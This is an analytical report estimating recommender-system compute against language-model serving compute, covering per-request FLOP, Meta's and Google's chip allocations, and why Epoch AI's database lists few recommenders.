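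Chip time can also depend on the number format, because the peak rate of the newest GPUs doubles with 8-bit numbers and doubles again with 4-bit numbers. A FLOP total usually counts all of these operations equally, so two developers with equal totals could have used very different amounts of chip time, even at the same MFU. Meta has not obtained the full speedup in GEM, where 8-bit arithmetic made its attention programs a little over 1.3 times as fast in the forward pass and 1.5 times as fast in the backward pass. Predictions of clicks and purchases are very sensitive to rounding, so Meta keeps 16-bit numbers in the parts of the model where small errors do the most harm.

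A lower total may also result from better engineering, as it did for ULTRA-HSTU. GEM previously used full attention, which compares every event in a user's history with every other event. Meta first restricted each event to a window of nearby ones, then divided the history into blocks of 64 and compared events only within each block. For a history of 16,384 events, full attention makes about 268 million comparisons and the block version about 1 million. Meta reports that the model maintained its quality.

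The data differ more than the hardware does. GEM learns from advertisements, records of what people did when they saw them, and facts such as location. Llama 3.1 405B learned from text, which includes explanations, arguments and computer code. Both kinds of model predict better as compute grows, but they predict different things. The loss Kaplan discusses measures how well a language model compresses text, while Meta's normalized entropy measures errors in predicting a person's response. There is no way to convert a reduction in one into a reduction in the other.

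Even among language models, more training compute does not reliably mean a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. According to IT之家, McCandlish credits better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains in capability but still regards compute as an important basis for AI research.

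Extra compute improves different abilities in a recommender than in a language model. Reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve scientific problems and write programs. GEM's training rewards accurate predictions about advertisements, and a run ten times larger would still not reward those other skills. The gains can still be worth a lot of money. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of both a 5% annual rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise for Instagram videos, and it sells more than $200 billion of advertising a year.

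## How does the computation of serving recommendations compare with that of serving chatbots?

A large language-model service probably does more arithmetic each day than the recommenders of a platform with billions of users. A mid-range estimate is about 46 times as much, but a rough check against Meta's hardware suggests that the gap could be far smaller. The largest unknown is the number of FLOP per recommendation request, which depends heavily on whether the system processes the user's history once per request or once for every candidate.

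### The cost of one request

*OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce team, describes how a shopping app usually narrows down which products to show a user, through retrieval, then a light "pre-rank" model, then a heavier "fine-rank" model. Every stage needs the same record of what the user has viewed and bought, and in older systems each stage processes that record again.

Let R be the FLOP needed to process the user's history, C the FLOP needed for one candidate, and N the number of candidates. The cost of a ranking stage is then

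N × (R + C) if the model scores each candidate separately, or

R + N × C if it processes the history once and shares the result.

*MELODI* (2026), a paper on a lightweight ranking model, reports that scoring 100 candidates separately takes 618.5 million FLOP, while processing the user's history once and sharing the result among them takes 43.8 million, a 14-fold reduction. These totals imply about 5.8 million FLOP for the history and 0.38 million for each candidate. With more candidates the reduction would rise only slightly, to 16-fold at most, because each candidate still needs its own computation.

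The relevant parts of a user's history depend on the candidate item. An old purchase of hiking boots matters more when the candidate is a tent than when it is a toaster. Many ranking models therefore mix the candidate with the history at an early layer. This improves predictions, but it makes every later result specific to that candidate, so those results can't be reused for other candidates.

### M-FALCON

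Scoring candidates separately repeats an extreme amount of computation in HSTU, the Meta recommender whose training compute reached GPT-3's on an annual basis. HSTU treats each candidate as the next entry in the user's history, so the whole history has to run through the network again for every candidate.

Zhai and colleagues avoid the repetition with an algorithm called M-FALCON. It places a batch of candidates after the history and blocks attention between them, so each candidate's score depends on the history but not on the other candidates. Each score is the same as it would be in a separate run.

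Scoring m candidates separately against a history of n entries, with each item represented by a vector of d numbers, takes on the order of m × n² × d operations for attention. With M-FALCON, attention takes on the order of (n + m)² × d. For a history of 8,192 entries and 1,024 candidates, separate scoring would need about 69 billion comparisons between entries, while M-FALCON would need about 85 million, roughly 800 times fewer.

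When there are more candidates, M-FALCON divides them into smaller batches and keeps the history's intermediate results in memory between batches. Language-model servers use the same technique, key-value caching, to avoid reprocessing a conversation for each new token. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, combining multiple batches with caching raised throughput by up to 1.99 times over a single batch of 1,024.

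Meta could serve a model 285 times as complex as its older deep learning recommendation model (DLRM) on the same hardware and still score 1.5 times as many candidates per second when there were 1,024 candidates, and 2.99 times as many when there were 16,384.

The factor of 285 probably describes the model's complexity before M-FALCON shares work among candidates, rather than the arithmetic the hardware did for each one. If the hardware had done 285 times as much arithmetic per candidate, it would have performed about 430 times as many FLOP per second as before (285 × 1.5). Even if the new model ran at the chips' full peak rate, the old one would have used less than 0.25% of that rate, whereas Kuaishou's older ranking model reached 4.6% in training. Multiplying the old system's FLOP by 285 would therefore probably greatly overstate the new system's computation.

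### Sharing work across the whole model

M-FALCON deals with attention, but most recommenders have other components that combine facts about the user with facts about the candidate. *ROCS* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to those components. It lets information pass from the request side of the network to the candidate side but never back, so everything on the request side is the same for all candidates and the model computes it once.

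The rule can reduce accuracy because part of the network no longer responds to the candidate. Chen and colleagues make up for this by enlarging the request side. The average computation per candidate is C + R/N, so with 100 candidates, 100 extra FLOP on the request side add only one FLOP per candidate.

In one test on public data, the original model used 1.49 million FLOP per candidate. A version that followed the rule averaged 0.14 million FLOP per candidate with 100 candidates per request, but its accuracy score fell from 0.791 to 0.785. The score is the chance that the model ranks an item the user responded to above one the user ignored. An enlarged version used 11.58 million FLOP once per request and 1.34 million per candidate, an average of 1.46 million. Its score was 0.794, slightly better than the original's with about the same computation.

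Cutting FLOP did not cut running time in proportion. When Chen and colleagues separated the shared arithmetic in one component, the component's running time fell by only 28.5%, because the GPU still had to copy the shared results for every candidate. They then improved the memory layout, removed the copying and overlapped the remaining steps, which increased the reduction to 75%.

Meta now uses the method in tens of production models. In tests that replayed traffic on H100 servers, it raised throughput by 47–196%. The gain was largest in ad retrieval, where each request has the most candidates. In three example live deployments, it saved 29–38% of computing capacity.

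ByteDance also shares the history across stages. OneTrans-V2 processes it once and uses the result for retrieval, pre-rank and fine-rank, which helped the company serve 3.2 times as many requests on the same hardware. The complete sequence of stages takes 662 billion FLOP per request, or 239 billion in a smaller version. These totals are unusually useful because most papers give the computation for one run of a model but not how many times it runs.

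### Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model

Meta's trillion-parameter Adaptive Ranking Model has been choosing ads on Instagram since late 2025. In March 2026, Meta described the model's complexity as "equivalent to the O(10 GFLOPs) per token" of leading language models. The model responds in about 100 milliseconds and reaches a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 35%. Among targeted users, ad conversions, such as purchases, rose by 3% and the click rate by 5%.

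The comparison with language models is vague in two ways. "O(10 GFLOPs)" means something of the order of 10 billion FLOP, not a measured value. It is also unclear what corresponds to a token, because the Adaptive Ranking Model doesn't write text one token at a time. The 10 billion FLOP could apply to a whole request, to each candidate or to each event in the user's history:

| What takes 10 billion FLOP | Assumed number per request | FLOP per request |
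|---|---|---|
| The whole request | 1 | 10^10 |
| One candidate | 100 | 10^12 |
| One event in the history | 1,000 | 10^13 |

The per-candidate reading seems most likely. Chen and colleagues list an advertisement-ranking model at Meta that averages on the order of 10 billion FLOP per candidate and 100 candidates per request. Several of them also worked on the Adaptive Ranking Model, and both systems share results inside the GPU in the same way. But they do not identify their test model as the Adaptive Ranking Model, so the two may be different models.

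The response time does not rule out any row in the table, because one H100 at 35% MFU performs about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP in 100 milliseconds, which is enough for any of them.

Taken literally, the comparison is with a fairly small language model. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, 10 billion FLOP per token implies 5 billion active parameters. Large dense models need far more, such as 350 billion FLOP per token for GPT-3 and 810 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. A capable model could need only 10 billion if it activates few of its parameters for each token.

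Meta also routes each request to a model whose complexity suits what Meta knows about the person's context and intent, so its largest model handles only some requests. Multiplying the number of Instagram ad requests by the computation the largest model uses per request would therefore overestimate the total.

### One feed request and one chatbot answer

At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a chatbot with 50 billion active parameters that reads 1,000 tokens of conversation and writes a 500-token answer uses

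1,500 × 2 × (50 × 10^9) = 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP.

If a recommendation request takes 10^12 FLOP and a chatbot response takes 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP, refreshing a feed 150 times uses about as much computation as asking a chatbot one question.

A recommender can do its work much faster than a chatbot because it can score its candidates in parallel. A language model can also process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it must generate its reply one token at a time, since each new token depends on the previous ones. A chatbot can take several seconds to reply, while a feed that took that long to load would lose users.

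### A daily estimate

For a whole day, the two totals are

recommender compute = requests × FLOP per request

language-model compute = tokens × 2 × active parameters.

Ding and colleagues describe their video platform as reaching billions of people daily. Suppose that 3 billion people use such a platform each day and make 10 to 100 requests each, each for a new set of posts or advertisements. That gives 30 billion to 300 billion requests a day, with 100 billion as a middle value. These figures are assumptions, not published counts, but the middle value of about 1.2 million requests per second is believable for a service of this size. For comparison, *DRanker* (2026) reports tens of thousands of requests per second for the Disney+ homepage.

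The evidence on FLOP per request is better. ByteDance's complete sequence takes 0.66 × 10^12 FLOP. ULTRA-HSTU, Meta's successor to HSTU, takes 0.44 × 10^12 FLOP per example with a history of about 16,000 events. This is a tenth of what the original HSTU needs at that length. The orders of magnitude in *ROCS* imply about 10^12 FLOP for ranking advertisements, another 10^12 for retrieving them and 10^11 for ranking ordinary posts. A reasonable central estimate is therefore 10^12 FLOP per request, with 10^11 for a lighter system and 10^13 for one that runs several heavy models on each request.

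For language models, the most useful recent figure comes from Google's parent company, Alphabet. As Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports, traffic through its API, the channel by which developers send requests to Google's models, reached nearly 32 billion tokens per minute:

(32 × 10^9) × 60 × 24 ≈ 4.6 × 10^13 tokens per day.

This excludes the Gemini app, which has more than a billion monthly users. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If those users averaged 10,000 tokens a day, ChatGPT would process 1.2 × 10^13 tokens a day, about a quarter of Google's API traffic.

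The number of active parameters is largely a guess, because the leading developers seldom publish it. The table's low value is 5 billion, the size implied by Meta's comparison, and its middle and high values are 50 billion and 200 billion. The low token count accounts for input that a server can reuse from memory, and the high count accounts for traffic outside the API.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
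|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation requests per day | 3 × 10^10 | 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 |
| FLOP per request | 10^11 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Recommender FLOP per day | 3 × 10^21 | 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Tokens per day | 2 × 10^13 | 4.6 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Active parameters | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Language-model FLOP per day | 2 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^25 |

With the middle values, the language-model service does 46 times as much arithmetic as the recommender. The recommender still does 10^23 FLOP a day, which is about 1,160 PF-days, or a third of GPT-3's training compute.

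The estimate of 10^23 FLOP per day for recommenders may well be too low. At 35% MFU, that would occupy only about 3,300 H100s, while Epoch AI assigns the equivalent of 830,000 to Meta's core business. If half of those GPUs served users at 10% MFU, they would perform 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day, almost as much as the middle estimate for language models.

Several things could explain that gap. One visit to an app can trigger separate requests for posts, advertisements, comments and notifications, and each request may run several models. Large models such as GEM also run in the background to produce predictions for training smaller models. Some chips are kept in reserve for busy hours. Others may be idle most of the time while data loads from memory, in which case the true total is lower than 3.5 × 10^24. The total can't be determined unless Meta publishes its FLOP per day or its average serving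 MFU.

### What would reverse the order

One way to see how much each assumption matters is to change it alone until the two totals are equal.

| Quantity | Middle value | Value at which the totals are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation requests per day | 100 billion | 4.6 trillion |
| FLOP per request | 10^12 | 4.6 × 10^13 |
| Tokens per day | 46 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 1.1 billion |

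For recommendations to match chatbots in computation through the number of requests alone, 3 billion people would each have to make about 1,500 requests per day, which is very unlikely. A lower token count is also very unlikely to close the gap, because Google's published traffic is already 46 times the break-even value. The chatbot models would otherwise have to average 1.1 billion active parameters, which is hard to believe for a leading service, although many API customers do use small models for simple jobs.

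FLOP per request is the most uncertain of the four inputs. It varies 100-fold across the table, compared with 40-fold for active parameters and about tenfold for each of the other two. The break-even value of 4.6 × 10^13 FLOP per request is slightly more than one H100 can do in 100 milliseconds at 35% MFU. A platform could reach it by spreading each request over several GPUs, or by running enough different models per request.

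Smaller changes to both assumptions together would also put the recommender ahead. If the recommender used 10^13 FLOP per request and the language model had 5 billion active parameters, the recommender would use 10^24 FLOP per day, about twice the language model's 4.6 × 10^23.

The result also depends heavily on sharing the user's history across candidates. If Meta had to repeat ULTRA-HSTU's 0.44 × 10^12 FLOP for each of 100 candidates, 100 billion requests would take 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the same as the language-model service. Meta would probably have deployed a smaller model instead. Some of the compute saved by M-FALCON and its successors has gone into larger recommenders, so total recommender compute has not fallen by nearly the factors reported in the papers.

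### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the user often sees only a summary of them. If the chatbot in the earlier example wrote 10,000 tokens of these steps before its 500-token answer, it would process 11,500 tokens instead of 1,500 and use 7.7 times as much computation.

Agents add to this because they call the model many times for one task. Suppose an agent fixes a software bug in 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of instructions, code and test results, for a total of 100,000 tokens. Processing these tokens once with 50 billion active parameters takes 10^16 FLOP, as much as 10,000 recommendation requests at the middle value. One person making 33 requests a day would take about ten months to reach that number.

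The agent's token count would be 2.55 million rather than 100,000 if it sent the entire record back to the model at each step. A server that caches the earlier text avoids most of the repeated arithmetic, although each new token must still attend to everything before it. Token volumes that include cached input can therefore overstate computation many times over, which is a serious weakness in any estimate based on API traffic. The estimate leaves out the computation for attention, which makes it lower than it would otherwise be.

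A few heavy users can account for a lot of tokens. OpenAI's heaviest internal user consumes 100 billion tokens a month, or 3.3 billion a day, according to its chief executive (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*). About 14,000 people at that rate would match all of Google's API traffic.

One person's agents may use as much computation as Disney+ uses to rank its homepage. The Disney+ recommender has about 7 million parameters and makes tens of millions of predictions per second. At 2 FLOP per parameter and 30 million predictions per second, it does about 0.4 PF-days of work per day. Serving OpenAI's heaviest user would take 3.9 PF-days per day on a model with 50 billion active parameters, or about 0.4 if nine-tenths of the tokens came from a cache. The Disney+ figure could be several times too low, because a network of this type may apply its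 parameters more than once per prediction.

Language-model traffic is also growing quickly. Google's API volume rose 40% in three months, a pace that would nearly quadruple it in a year, and ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. Agents can also keep producing tokens while their users sleep. Requests to a recommender depend on people's screen time, so growth in recommender compute has to come mainly from more FLOP per request.

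Recommenders can't easily add reasoning to a request because of the time limit. *TGR* (2026), a paper on Tencent's recommenders, reports that each stage must finish within tens of milliseconds for almost all requests. Tencent therefore runs a separate "Think" model offline, which predicts what a user may want and stores its conclusions as a few tokens. The live recommender uses those tokens instead of repeating the reasoning. Most of the computation then depends on how often Tencent refreshes the stored conclusions, and a count of FLOP per request would not include it.

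## What share of AI computing goes to recommendation now?

Meta has not published a newer version of the 79% figure from 2019. The nearest substitute is an outside estimate that Meta's core business, chiefly recommendation, had about half of the company's AI chips at the end of 2025. A rough calculation puts recommendation's share of AI computing worldwide between 4% and 25%. That share may be falling even though the fleets of chips used for recommendation are growing.

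### How Meta divides its computing

The estimate of about half, also used above to compare fleets, comes from Epoch AI. It assigns 48% of Meta's operating AI chips to the core business, with a 90% range of 19% to 67%, and the rest to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI set the range largely by judgement, because Meta does not disclose the split. Its evidence included a mid-2025 podcast in which analysts said they thought 50–60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommenders. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the computing that Meta added in 2025 to the Superintelligence Labs.

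The 79% and 48% figures are not directly comparable. The older figure, 79%, is a share of processor time for running models, while the 48% also covers training and weights each chip by its peak speed. The 48% compares somewhat better with recommendation's share of Meta's AI power capacity around 2020, which was about two-thirds by the estimate above. A fall from two-thirds to a half is plausible, but both numbers are uncertain.

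In its results for the first quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) expected most of that year's capital expenditure to go to its core business. That spending includes buildings and servers that have nothing to do with AI, so recommendation may still receive less than half of the AI spending. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of capital expenditure is for AI and 51% is for the core business. If all the non-AI spending belongs to the core business, it accounts for 30 of those 51 percentage points. The other 21 points go to recommenders, which is only 30% of the AI spending. If AI takes 60% of the total, the same reasoning leaves recommenders with 18% of the AI spending. Their share could also be much higher, since "most" may mean well over 51%.

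By October 2025, after a hiring spree for its Superintelligence Labs, Meta's emphasis had changed. On that month's earnings call, Meta (2025) said that capital expenditure would grow in 2026 for the Superintelligence Labs, "core AI" and non-AI needs, with the labs' needs growing the most. This suggests that recommendation's share was falling, but Meta gave no amounts from which to calculate how far.

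*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. The company expected to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, about twice its forecast of $70–72 billion for 2025. Capital expenditure does not include computing that Meta rents from other companies. Epoch AI assigns all of this rented computing to the Superintelligence Labs.

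On its July 2026 earnings call, Meta (2026) said that a "substantial amount" of its computing went to training models for the lab. The rest had to cover recommendation and advertising, new consumer products, agents for businesses and access to its models for outside developers. Meta was also considering selling computing power directly, which would count as neither recommendation nor language-model work.

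Recommenders still appear to have uses for more chips. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the apps and the advertising business as "compute-starved" on the October 2025 call. In July 2026, the finance chief, Susan Li, said the core business still had profitable uses for computing that Meta could not supply. Zuckerberg expected that recommendation and advertising could absorb much of any computing that AI research did not need. Li recalled that spare capacity had been very valuable in expanding Reels, Meta's short-video format. The split therefore depends on what managers choose to fund, and they can change it fairly quickly because a GPU that trains a language model one year could rank videos the next.

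Meta doubled the number of GPUs that train GEM in the last quarter of 2025, according to *2026* (2026), a company post about its advertising products. Over the 12 months that include that quarter, GEM's training FLOPs rose fourfold and its MFU doubled, so the additional GPUs may explain most of the remaining factor of two.

### Chips missing from the estimate

Meta also designs its own chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) series, which Epoch AI leaves out. Meta made the first one for recommendation. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) cites Meta's paper on that chip, subtitled "First generation silicon targeting Meta's recommendation systems". The series has since expanded to training models as well as running them. *HCCL* (2026), a paper on how MTIA chips exchange data, cites a conference paper that introduces MTIA-3 as Meta's first training chip.

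Leaving out Meta's MTIA chips probably understates the recommenders' share, but not by much for 2025. MTIA volumes were fairly small that year, and Epoch AI believes that Meta produces far fewer chips than Google or Amazon. If MTIA had added the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, all for recommendation, the core business would have had 1.03 million of Meta's 1.92 million H100 equivalents, or 54% instead of 48%. Counting in H100 equivalents would also undervalue any chip whose strength was the memory access that embedding lookups need, because the unit measures peak arithmetic.

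AMD's GPUs are a larger uncertainty, because they make up about a fifth of the computing power Meta owns and Epoch AI does not know what Meta uses them for. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's use of AMD GPUs for training, cites the original DLRM paper and a new benchmark for recommenders, a slight hint that recommendation is one of the uses.

### What is left for recommendation at Google

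Google's figures for October 2022 showed that recommenders ran on 24% of the TPU v4 chips it was using for training. Google has also said that about half of its machine-learning computing went to Google Cloud in 2025, which leaves a rough ceiling of half for recommenders that year. It expected Cloud's share to be slightly more than half in 2026. That share includes chips that outside customers rent and most of the computing for business use of the Gemini models.

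Recommenders for YouTube, search and advertising have to share the other half with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 57% of that half, with a range of 40% to 81%. This leaves

0.50 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 22%

of Google's AI computing for all other internal work, or 10% to 30% over the full range. At the end of 2025, Google had an estimated 3.42 million H100 equivalents in operation, so the central figure is about 740,000. Recommendation cannot have had all of them, because Google also runs translation, maps and other services on its chips.

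Comparing Google with Meta provides a check, because their advertising revenues are similar. If Google's recommenders used as much computing as Meta's core business (830,000 H100 equivalents), they would need 24% of Google's operating chips, which is slightly above the central ceiling but within the range.

The figure could be much lower. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's computing capacity. If that is right and Google Cloud takes 50%, only about 10% remains for recommenders, every other internal service and the consumer version of Gemini. Epoch AI points out that the two figures are hard to reconcile. It is also unclear whether Google's 50% figure refers to electrical power, money or FLOP/s.

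### A growing fleet with a shrinking share

Recommendation's share of the world's AI computing changes each year according to a simple rule:

new share = old share × (growth of the recommender fleet ÷ growth of all AI computing)

If the recommender fleet doubled each year while the world's total AI computing power tripled, recommendation's share would fall by a third each year. After three years, the fleet would be eight times as large, but its share would be about 30% of what it had been.

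The share of the world's AI computing used by Meta's core business may have fallen slightly during 2025, even as the amount grew. Epoch AI estimates that Meta was operating the equivalent of 562,000 H100s at the end of 2024, with 55% of them outside its language-model division. That makes about 310,000 for the core business, compared with 830,000 a year later. The core fleet therefore grew 2.7 times, while, according to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing tripled.

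| End of year | Meta's core business, in H100 equivalents | World, in H100 equivalents | Core business as a share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.31 million | 5.3 million | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 0.83 million | 16 million | 5.2% |
| 2026, assumed | 1.6 million | 48 million | 3.3% |

The 2025 world total is Epoch AI's estimate of chips in operation, which assumes that a chip goes into use one quarter after its sale. The 2024 total is a third of the 2025 total.

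The fall from 5.8% to 5.2% is well within the margin of error. Meta's core business would have kept its share of the world's computing if its fleet had tripled to 930,000 chips, leaving 46% of Meta's chips for the Superintelligence Labs. That 46% is well within the estimated range, so recommendation's share may have risen in 2025.

The last row is a scenario for 2026. Meta owned the equivalent of 0.83 million H100s at the end of 2024 and 2.31 million at the end of 2025, an increase of about 1.5 million. If it spends nearly twice as much in 2026 and each dollar buys 30% more computing, it will add about 3.7 million, making its fleet 2.6 times as large as a year before. In the scenario, the chips in operation grow by the same factor, the core business's portion falls from 48% to 35%, and the world total triples again. Meta's recommender fleet then almost doubles but its share of the world's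 computing falls by more than a third.

The core fleet would stop growing only if its share of Meta's chips fell to about 18%. That seems unlikely, because Meta reports that core AI is growing and is short of computing power. The purchasing estimate may be a little high, though, since GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

Language-model developers have added to the world total faster than most companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Recommendation's share can therefore fall as companies without social networks grow, even if Meta and Google move no chips away from it.

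### Bounding the share worldwide

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ownership alone does not show how much of that power goes to recommendation, because most of these companies rent chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, own very little of the hardware they use.

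The five language-model developers that Epoch AI tracks had the equivalent of an estimated 6.1 million H100s, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. That left at most 62% for recommendation. This is a loose upper limit, because much of the remainder went to smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and work in fields such as video generation, biology and robotics.

A narrower range requires assumptions about three groups. The percentages for Meta come from Epoch AI's range. In the high case for Google, recommendation uses all the internal computing that DeepMind does not use. In the low case, it uses about half of a smaller remainder. Subtracting the shares of Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, leaves about 7.3 million H100 equivalents for everyone else.

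| Fleet | Size in H100 equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.72 million | 19% | 48% | 67% |
| Google | 3.42 million | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 7.3 million | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Recommendation, total | | 0.65 million | 2.1 million | 4.0 million |
| Share of the world's 16 million | | 4% | 13% | 25% |

The percentages for everyone else are guesses, and they account for half of the difference between the low and high totals. This group includes ByteDance and Kuaishou, whose main products are video feeds, along with Amazon's shop and thousands of companies that rent machines. Kuaishou's and ByteDance's published training jobs used hundreds of GPUs, but those figures do little to narrow the guesses, because each company's fleet also serves every user and trains many other models.

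Recommendation thus had at most about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, unless companies other than Meta and Google used surprisingly many for it. These shares weight chips by peak speed. Recommenders usually reach a lower MFU than language models, so their share of the FLOP performed would be smaller. With the middle values, recommendation would have 13% of the chips but about 7% of the FLOP if recommenders reached 20% MFU and everything else reached 40%.

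### Language models inside recommenders

All of these estimates assume that each chip is used either for recommendation or for language models. In March 2026 that was still a fair description of Meta's ranking systems. Digiday's *‘Not a big part of the work’* reports that Li, at a conference that month, described language models as "not a big part" of the ranking work.

Language models already had a role elsewhere in the process. By July, according to Meta, a language model was labelling every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram by features such as topic and tone. Both the ranking models and the systems that enforce Meta's content rules can use these labels. Meta had also added a generative model to ad retrieval. It uses language models to reason about ads and a person's preferences together, instead of scoring every possible ad separately.

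Meta could classify this computation in several ways. Labelling a post so that Instagram can recommend it counts as recommendation if Meta goes by purpose, but as language-model inference if it goes by type of model. If Meta goes by department, the work could belong to the Superintelligence Labs, which develop Muse, the family of models that Meta has begun to use for some of the labelling, or to the core business, which benefits from the labels. Epoch AI tries to separate frontier AI from core activities such as advertising, but acknowledges that the line is not clean.

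The trend in recommendation's share can depend on whether computing is counted by purpose or by type of model. Suppose a company uses 40% of its chips for conventional recommenders, 10% for language models that help with recommendation and 50% for chatbots. Two years later, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. Recommendation's share has stayed at 50% if counted by purpose, but has fallen from 40% to 20% if counted by type of model.

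How much this matters depends on where the language model sits. Labelling is cheap because the model reads each post once, however many people see it. Suppose Instagram receives 500 million public posts a day and a model with 10 billion active parameters reads 2,000 tokens for each. The daily computation is

(500 × 10^6) × 2,000 × 2 × (10 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^22 FLOP,

which about 800 H100s could perform at an MFU of 30%. That is 0.1% of the core business's fleet, so it makes almost no difference to the share where Meta books it.

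But running the same model on every recommendation request would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day, assuming 100 billion daily requests of 1,000 tokens each. This is enough to occupy 78,000 H100s, or 9% of that fleet. A larger model or longer inputs would raise the figure. The accounting problem is therefore likely to grow as companies start using language models to choose what people see, instead of just to prepare data.

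Training raises the same difficulty. Meta trains Muse for its chatbot and agents, then also uses it to label videos. One could count part of the training as recommendation, according to how much each product uses the model, or count none of it on the grounds that Meta would have trained Muse anyway. Meta is also developing what it calls "LLM-native" recommenders, and in the first half of 2026 it continuously pretrained a large model on recommendation data. Such a system is designed like a language model but used for recommendation. The Adaptive Ranking Model is easier to classify because it is plainly a recommender, even though Meta calls it "LLM-scale".

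## Why do public databases of AI training compute contain so few recommenders?

Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of AI models and their training compute, and fewer than 1% of its entries have recommendation as their only domain. Its written criteria do not exclude recommenders, but they are scarce mainly because Epoch AI searches in places where production recommenders seldom appear, and because its usual methods of estimating compute do not work for them. Adding the missing systems would hardly change the trend in the largest training runs, but it could greatly increase the number of models that count as large.

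### How many entries there are

On 13 June 2026 the database held 3,545 models. Epoch AI considers its coverage most thorough for language models (1,801 entries) and vision models (536 entries) developed since 2018. It warns that coverage is probably worse in more specialised domains, such as audio generation.

The only available count of recommenders is in *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a University of Calgary student's report on a slightly older copy of the database with 3,237 entries. In that copy, 21 entries had the domain "Recommendation", or 0.7% of those with any domain, compared with 1,415 for language and 375 for biology. The true number could be higher, because another 289 entries had rarer combinations of domains, some of which may include recommendation. Malik does not list the 21 by name or by compute, so it is unclear whether HSTU, Wukong, OneRec or GEM is among them.

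Epoch AI tracks the companies that run the largest recommenders. The same copy of its database had 93 entries for Meta's AI research groups, 93 for Alibaba, 79 for Google and 36 for ByteDance. Even if all 21 recommenders came from these four companies, they would be only 7% of the companies' 301 entries. By comparison, Instagram alone had more than 1,000 models in production in 2025.

Recommenders are even rarer among the largest models. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that some regulations also use. In October 2024 it listed 221 models, of which 198 were language models. The other uses it mentions are games, image and video generation, biological sequences and robotics. The 33 largest entries in *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI table from early 2025, were each trained with at least about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and none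 is a recommender. One is an Nvidia video model for robotics, and the rest are language models, many of which also process images.

However, most published recommenders used too little training compute to qualify for a list that starts at 10^23 FLOP. By the estimates above, Wukong's largest run and OneRec's initial run fell below that threshold. GEM passes it in about a day of training, but came too late for either of those lists.

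### Which recommenders would meet the criteria

Epoch AI accepts a model into its database if it has a learning component, has been trained and has reliable documentation. It then marks some models as notable. A model can qualify through more than 5,000 citations, more than one million monthly active users, high training cost, state-of-the-art performance or historical significance. Staff can also mark a model as notable at their discretion.

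The test of use is the easiest for a recommender to meet. OneRec and the HSTU-based models both serve far more than a million people. The wording suits chatbots better, though, because people knowingly use chatbots but not ranking models. Epoch AI does not specify whether someone who sees a model's choices counts as its user. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the criteria that was clearer on this point. It covered models deployed in an important context, such as a widely used search engine, and a social media feed is surely comparable.

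To meet the cost test, a model must cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. The most expensive entry in Malik's copy cost about $388 million, so the threshold was about $3.9 million. The costs in the table below are based on the earlier price of $1.30 per H100-hour and an assumed MFU of 30% for Wukong and HSTU and 22% for GEM. The OneRec cost is based on its reported GPU time, priced as if it were H100 time.

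| System | Serves over a million people | Approximate training cost | Over 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong, largest run | An experiment | $17,000 | No |
| OneRec, initial run | Yes | $130,000 | No |
| HSTU, one year at the end of the ranking axis | Yes, in deployed versions | $440,000 | Yes |
| GEM, 30 days | Yes, through the models it helps train | $4.5–8.5 million | Yes |

Only GEM would pass the cost test, after two to four weeks of training. A full year of HSTU's training would cost less than half the basic $1 million threshold. Doubling the rental price would not change which systems pass. A production recommender therefore has a good claim to notability because of how many people it reaches, but usually not because of its training cost.

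### Missing totals

Recommenders are missing from Epoch AI's compute charts because their training totals are unpublished and the charts can only plot models with a compute estimate. But the database itself can include models without one. In Malik's copy, 57% of all entries had no figure for training compute.

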